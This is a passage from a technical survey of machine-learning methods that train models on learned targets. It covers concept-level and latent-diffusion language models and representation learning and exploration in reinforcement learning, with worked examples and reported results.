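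That comparison favours the new model, which has as many weights as a 40-layer OLMo, while OLMo-3-7B has 32 layers. The team therefore also trained larger versions of OLMo on the first 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than a 34-layer version, which used about the same computation. It nearly matched the loss of a 40-layer version of its own size with 85 per cent of the computation. There is still a saving, but it is much smaller than the 51.3 per cent figure suggests.

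Some of NCP-ArchPreview's improvement is unrelated to concepts and comes from extra connections that let each layer reuse the outputs of earlier layers. In a model with a billion weights, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032. A cleaner test used models based on a version of OLMo with 3 billion weights and gave the baseline similar connections. With nearly equal computation, the concept model's average loss over 150 billion tokens was 2.3707, compared with 2.3805 for the baseline.

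The same experiment also trained the baseline to predict the token after next as well as the next token, which lengthens the target without using learned units. This lowered the baseline's loss by 0.0065 but took about 16 per cent more computation. The concept model's loss was 0.0098 lower than the baseline's, and it used slightly less computation than the baseline. Combining the two methods lowered the loss by 0.0141. Predicting concepts therefore provides some benefit that predicting an extra token does not, though part of that benefit again comes from the concept layers rather than the concept loss.

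On practical tests, NCP-ArchPreview averaged 49.0 per cent after the main training run, compared with 46.6 per cent for OLMo-3-7B. After a second stage on 100 billion selected tokens, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, and NCP-ArchPreview was slightly worse at writing code. The predicted concepts affect what the model writes, since retraining only the codebooks and their prediction layers (17 million weights) raised its average on two maths tests from 30.6 to 34.8 per cent.

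### Diffusion in a learned text space

A latent diffusion language model depends more heavily on its learned units, because it generates a whole passage as vectors before turning any of it into words. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* shows how to train the encoder, diffusion network and decoder together. A frozen GPT-2 turns the text into vectors $h$, and a trainable encoder converts these into latents $z$. The diffusion network learns to recover $z$ from a noisy version, as in image generation. The latents then shrink, as usual, because small latents are easy to recover.

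Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues combined five measures against this and related problems. They scored the generated text with Mauve, a measure of how closely it resembles real text overall, on which real text scores 100. The table compares settings for each part of the recipe. The rows have different baselines, since the researchers kept different settings fixed in each experiment:

| Part of the recipe | Weaker setting | Stronger setting |
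|---|---|---|
| Input to the encoder | Word embeddings learned from scratch: 3.0 | GPT-2's vectors: 15.1 |
| Decoder loss | Predicting tokens: 15.1 | Squared error on GPT-2's vectors: 81.7 |
| Warm-up | None: 0.4 | 50,000 steps: 67.0 |
| Choice of noise levels | Uniform: 11.8 | Adaptive: 81.7 |
| Noise added before decoding | Standard deviation 0.1: 0.6 | Standard deviation 3: 89.1 |

GPT-2's vectors $h$ help because they already describe each word in its context. They also give the decoder a fixed target to reconstruct from the encoder's output $z$. If the decoder must identify the exact tokens, the encoder has to keep "big" and "large" far apart so that noise doesn't make the decoder mistake one for the other. With squared error, the encoder can keep them close together, because their GPT-2 vectors are similar and a blend of the two adds little error. Adding a loss for predicting the exact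 tokens to the squared error lowered the score from 81.7 to 64.9.

The warm-up controls how strongly the diffusion loss can change the encoder. In place of $z$, the diffusion network receives

$$\gamma z+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sg}(z).$$

This always equals $z$, but it multiplies the gradient to the encoder by $\gamma$. Training starts with $\gamma$ near 0, which is almost a full stop-gradient, and raises it to 1. By then, reconstruction has trained the encoder to produce useful latents. Without the warm-up, the latents shrank quickly and the generated text became repetitive.

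Adaptive sampling decides how much noise to add to each training example. The best mixture of noise levels depends on the latents, which keep changing, so the program tracks the loss at 100 levels and samples most often where the loss rises fastest from one level to the next. Even with a warm-up of only 10,000 steps, this raised the score to 81.7, higher than uniform sampling achieved with any warm-up. Adaptive sampling and warm-up may therefore partly substitute for each other.

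Adding noise to the latents before decoding prevents the encoder from storing information in tiny differences. Shrinking the latents then makes reconstruction worse, as with SpeeDiff's pixel loss. Too much noise, however, can make the latents unreadable. With a standard deviation of 4, the score fell from 89.1 to 0.4 because the diffusion loss kept the latents from growing enough to compensate. This run still had the best generative perplexity, which measures how well another language model predicts the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

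The most direct evidence for joint training comes from freezing the encoder. When the same autoencoder was first trained with the same noise and then frozen, a diffusion network trained on its latents scored 34.0, compared with 89.1 for joint training. An autoencoder designed to give smooth latents scored 53.4. These experiments used small networks and passages of 128 tokens, and the main comparisons were with other diffusion language models. They do not show that the method can compete with large models that generate one token at a time.

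### Fixed targets beneath the learned ones

None of these methods depends on learned targets alone. H-Net is still trained to predict bytes and ConceptLM to predict tokens, while the sentence-by-sentence model and the diffusion model start from GPT-2, which learned its vectors by predicting tokens. These methods therefore avoid the circular dependence more than they break it, because a fixed target first makes the representation informative and the larger units then build on it.

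That is still useful if the model can learn something from larger units that it learns only slowly from tokens. Korchinski and colleagues' theory predicts that latent targets help more at higher levels of abstraction. ConceptLM's concept loss produces only a small gain, perhaps because its units always cover four tokens and are only one level above them. H-Net can learn longer units and stack them, but it never predicts them, so it does not test the theory either.

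Data2vec learned from text without a token loss, so one is not strictly necessary. But the text version of I-JEPA that Dinh and Vo trained also lacked one, and its representations were useless for classifying film reviews. Liu, Song and colleagues removed the concept and codebook losses in turn, but never the token loss. Removing the token loss partway through training would show whether the concepts can keep improving without it.

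## When the objective is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions in an environment and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. A language model has a fixed target at every token, but an agent may act for a long time without receiving any reward.

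Suppose a robot with a camera has to find its way out of a maze, and the only reward is 1 at the exit. A standard method, Q-learning, trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that leads to state $s'$ and brings reward $\rho$, training lowers

$$\big(\rho+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Until the robot reaches the exit, every reward is 0, so a network that estimates 0 everywhere has no error. The encoder then gets no gradient, and a constant representation does as well as an accurate map. If the way out takes ten correct choices among three passages, a robot that chooses at random will get them all right about once in 59,000 attempts.

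The robot would do better to explore on purpose, but this leads back to the chicken-and-egg problem that Yarats and colleagues described. The robot needs a representation to tell which corridors are new, but it needs varied images to learn one. Comparing pixels is not enough, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels in a familiar corridor.

### Prototypes as a record of familiar places

Proto-RL, the method that Yarats and colleagues proposed, trains the representation and the exploration together, without any reward from the environment. It adapts SwAV's balanced groups to an agent's camera images, with 512 learned vectors, called prototypes, as the group centres. Each training step works as follows:

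1. The student encodes the image at time $t$ and predicts probabilities $p_t$ over the prototypes.
2. A moving-average teacher encodes the next image. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm turns the result into a target $q_{t+1}$, giving every prototype an equal share of the batch.
3. Gradient descent lowers $-q_{t+1}\cdot\log p_t$ by adjusting the student and the prototypes together.
4. The program calculates how novel the next image is and trains the exploring agent with that novelty as its reward. The gradient from this step does not reach the encoder.

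The novelty reward is the distance from the new representation $z_{t+1}$ to its third-nearest neighbour in a list of 2,048 earlier ones:

$$\hat\rho_t=\|z_{t+1}-\mathrm{NN}_3(z_{t+1})\|.$$

Suppose each representation is a single number, and the list contains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from one room and 0.9 from the corridor outside. Another image of the room, at 0.2, earns a reward of 0.1, while another image of the corridor, at 0.9, earns 0.7. The agent therefore keeps returning to the corridor until the corridor is familiar. If the encoder had also placed the corridor at 0.2, going there would have earned no more than staying in the room.

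The prototypes also determine which representations go on the list. If the agent's memory held 990 images of the room and 10 of the corridor, a random sample of 100 would contain about one corridor image, and the corridor would still seem new after ten visits. Proto-RL instead draws the same number of candidates for each prototype, so rarely visited places make up more of the list than they would in a random sample. The loop can start because even an untrained encoder preserves some differences between images and the agent takes its first 1,000 steps at random.

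After this reward-free phase, Yarats and colleagues froze the encoder and prototypes and introduced a task. The agent then trained on $\rho+0.2\,\hat\rho$, so it kept exploring while it learned the task. They tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, using only camera images, with 500,000 steps in each phase. Proto-RL outperformed random exploration and APT, an earlier method that also rewards distance from past representations, on all eight tasks. It also beat DrQ, which had trained on the task reward for the full million steps, on six.

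The agent that explored randomly also trained its encoder by a different method, so comparing against it does not isolate the value of good exploration. A better test removed the novelty reward from the second phase only. Performance fell, most clearly on tasks with rare rewards, but remained competitive with the other methods. The pretrained representation was therefore useful without the extra exploration, and the exploration improved performance further.

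### Training the encoder while rewards are absent

An agent can also train its encoder on an auxiliary objective, a second loss that it can compute at every step whether or not it receives a reward. For example, it can reconstruct its camera image or predict its next representation. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, combined the prediction of the next representation with the prediction of rewards. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $\hat R$ predicts the reward and $\hat P$ the next representation, the two losses are

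$$\big|\rho-\hat R(\phi(s),a)\big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big\|\phi(s')-\hat P(\phi(s),a)\big\|.$$

A representation that is zero everywhere makes the second loss zero but leaves the first one large. Gelada and colleagues observed this conflict in DonutWorld, where an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a track. Early in training, gradient descent tended to reach the zero representation. Later it reached a representation with a small prediction error but a much lower reward error, and after a few thousand steps the two-number representation matched the agent's position on the track.

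The one-number model shows why the encoder shrinks first. Let $x$ be the current brightness and $y$ the next one, and suppose that the reward equals $x$. The reward predictor multiplies the representation $wx$ by $h$. With squared errors and the best predictor of the next representation, the loss and its slope are

$$L=w^2(1-r^2)+(1-hw)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=2w(1-r^2)-2h(1-hw).$$

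At first $h$ is small, so the first term of the slope dominates and $w$ shrinks. As $h$ grows, the second term becomes stronger and pulls $w$ back up. If $h$ cannot exceed 1, $w$ settles at $1/(2-r^2)$, or 0.74 for $r=0.8$. Without a limit on $h$, the encoder could keep shrinking while the reward predictor compensated. Gelada and colleagues penalised predictors whose output changes too steeply, which has a similar effect.

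In the maze, however, the reward is always 0 until the robot finds the exit. Predicting it requires no information, so nothing stops $w$ from going to zero. Predicting rewards can therefore prevent collapse only after the agent has found some.

The theory behind DeepMDP has the same dependence on exploration. Let $V(s)$ be the future reward that an agent with a given behaviour can expect from state $s$, and $d(s)$ how often it visits that state. For behaviours whose value changes smoothly with the representation, at a rate of at most $K$, Gelada and colleagues proved that

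$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)|\le K\|\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_2)\|+\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac1{d(s_1)}+\frac1{d(s_2)}\Big),$$

where $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the average errors in predicting rewards and representations. If both errors are zero, two states with the same representation must have the same value. But suppose that $\gamma=0.99$, the errors add up to only 0.001, and the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in each state. The last term is then 20, which tells us nothing about a maze where no value exceeds 1.

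Adding the DeepMDP losses to a standard agent improved its performance on almost all of the 60 Atari games tested. Predicting the next representation also worked better than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next frame. Gelada and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail in the frames, which a model has to encode if it predicts pixels. They also warn that an uninformative representation is often much harder to escape in Atari than in DonutWorld, and suggest a reconstruction loss as one way to help.

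Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, examined these effects on a board of 64 squares with a hidden reward. They compared three agents. The first was trained on reward alone, the second also pushed the representations of randomly chosen observations apart, and the third did both and predicted its next representation. With ten numbers in the representation, all three learned the task, but the predicting agent needed the fewest training steps. It also coped better with a smaller representation. In the agent trained on reward alone, more of the encoder's outputs stayed at zero throughout the task.

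The benefit disappeared when the moves became very random, because there was little to predict. When Fang and Stachenfeld froze the encoder and scrambled the connections between squares, the predicting agent learned the new task more slowly than the agent trained only to push representations apart. The board was small enough to explore with random moves, so these experiments test how an auxiliary loss shapes a representation, but not whether it helps an agent find a distant reward.

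### What a task leaves out

A representation shaped by rewards can discard a lot of information without harming performance on the task. Gelada and colleagues showed this in a version of DonutWorld with four identical tracks, where the agent started on a random one. The learned representation hardly distinguished between the tracks, because the same behaviour earned the same reward on each. If a later task rewarded the agent only on the third track, a frozen encoder would be of little use.

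An encoder trained without rewards can keep more information that later tasks might need, but it may also keep distractions. Suppose a television in the maze shows random patterns. An encoder that reconstructs images has to record each pattern, and it may represent each new one as far from the earlier ones. A robot that seeks novelty would then have a reason to stay in front of the television. Encoders trained with latent prediction or inverse dynamics can leave out the television, but also LeCun's pedestrian.

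Fang and Stachenfeld found that predicting further ahead made a representation more reusable. They moved the reward to another square, froze the encoder and retrained only the part that estimates values. Agents trained to predict further ahead learned the new goal faster, and their representations separated the far corners of the board more clearly. The representation of the agent trained on reward alone tended to spread out the squares around the old goal.

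### Preparing for many possible rewards

If the eventual task is unknown, researchers can invent rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that train on many random reward functions, in the hope that a varied enough sample will cover the real task's reward. In the maze, a program could invent a reward for reaching each of a hundred places, and the encoder would get a useful gradient long before the robot found the exit. But random functions of the pixels would mostly reward particular colours and textures. The program needs a representation of places before it can define rewards for reaching them.

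Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, learn the features that define the rewards as part of training. They consider every reward that is a weighted sum of learned features, $\rho(s)=\psi(s)\cdot z$, where the weights $z$ specify the task. The future reward is then the same weighted sum of the features the agent will encounter:

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a)\cdot z,$$

where $F$ is the expected discounted total of $\psi$ over future states. Suppose that one feature marks the kitchen and the other the exit, and that $F$ is (6, 0.1) for turning left and (1, 0.7) for turning right. A reward for being in the kitchen, $z=(1,0)$, favours left, while a reward for reaching the exit, $z=(0,1)$, favours right. In fact $F$ also depends on how the agent will behave afterwards, so the method trains a separate behaviour for each $z$.

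A predictor $T$ learns to estimate $F$ from a second representation of the state, $\phi(s)$, by lowering

$$\big\|T(\phi(s),a,z)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\psi(s')+\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\big)\big\|^2.$$

The target consists of the next state's features and the discounted prediction from that state, with a stop-gradient (sg) on both. The method can therefore learn about the distant future from recordings of single steps. Bagatella and colleagues extended Tang and colleagues' stop-gradient theory to show that an idealised version of the method does not collapse when suitably initialised. The practical version also uses moving-average targets and a penalty that keeps the features different from one another.

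When someone specifies a task, the program estimates $z$ by linear regression from examples of states and their rewards, then selects the corresponding behaviour without further training. On 65 movement, navigation and object-handling tasks from 13 datasets, TD-JEPA matched or beat earlier methods of this kind. Its advantage was clearest when it learned from pixels.

Like LeWorldModel, TD-JEPA learns from existing recordings, so something else must have explored the environment. It also needs examples of the reward. If the recordings don't reveal where the exit is, the regression has only zeros to fit. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* that the most useful result of pretraining in such cases is the exploring behaviour itself.

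### Exploration since Proto-RL

Novelty rewards do not necessarily produce a good explorer, because they keep changing. Once a room is familiar, the agent stops earning rewards there and moves on, but the room may become attractive again after the network has partly forgotten it. Pratticò and colleagues found that agents trained with several methods, including APT, visited many regions and recorded varied images during training, but often concentrated on one region by the end.

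Their own method, ROVER, rewards even coverage directly. With a finite number of states, it minimises $\sum_s d(s)^2$, where $d(s)$ is again the share of time spent in state $s$. With four rooms, the sum is 1 if the agent stays in one room, 0.5 if it divides its time equally between two, and 0.25 if it divides its time equally among all four. With camera images, ROVER also counts time spent in states whose learned representations are similar, so what counts as even coverage still depends on the encoder.

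Unexplored regions cause another problem because ROVER's world model predicts a vector close to zero for actions unlike any in its data. A zero vector adds nothing to the score, so the agent appears to cover unknown territory without penalty. Pratticò and colleagues added an imaginary "sink" state with a fixed penalty, and assigned to it whatever the model could not predict from its data. In a demanding test where the model kept only its latest batch of experience, the agent without the sink went back and forth among the first few rooms, while the agent with it kept expanding the area it explored.

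ROVER covered a maze and a row of five rooms with fewer samples than the comparison methods, and its final behaviour could cover them again with about a tenth as many samples. Pratticò and colleagues designed these small environments, which had four possible actions, to expose the failures they were studying.

An agent can also explore by setting itself goals. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), one agent searches for goals that are hard for another, and a program selects those of intermediate difficulty for training. On unfamiliar tasks in small grid worlds, this training worked better than learning from scratch. But the program that generates the goals can access the environment's full state, and by default it defines a goal by the number of objects of each type. Pappalardo therefore supplied the representation used to define the goals.

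Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They combined 24 exploration rewards, including Proto-RL's, with three ways of training the representation of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. The exploration rewards affected the world model only through the experience they led the agent to collect. A separate part of the agent learned the task from recorded rewards, without changing the world model or the exploration.

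On 25 control tasks where the agent received readings of its own joints, many of the exploration rewards matched the scores of an agent trained on the task, after a million steps. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, the agent received only images, and the best combination reached 51 per cent of the task-trained score after five million steps. Many rewards for visiting rare states, the family that includes Proto-RL, no longer helped there, but simple curiosity, which rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong, did well. Joint readings are almost a ready-made representation, which may explain part of the gap, but Craftax also requires much longer sequences of different actions.

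Reconstructing images generally worked better than the two methods without reconstruction, even though it makes the model encode irrelevant detail. Craftax has simple tiled graphics, so that detail may do more harm in natural video. One of the other two methods, from *R2-Dreamer* (2026), aligns the world model's state with the encoder's output for the current image. With this method, agents transferred well between walking tasks when they received joint readings, but reconstruction did better when they received images.

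*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports that a world model without reconstruction can match the standard Dreamer on Crafter, the game that Craftax reimplements. This is compatible with Keller and colleagues' result if rewards helped shape the Dreamer-CDP world model, as they do in standard Dreamer training. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, rewards could not shape the world model during pretraining, and reconstruction may have provided some of the missing signal.
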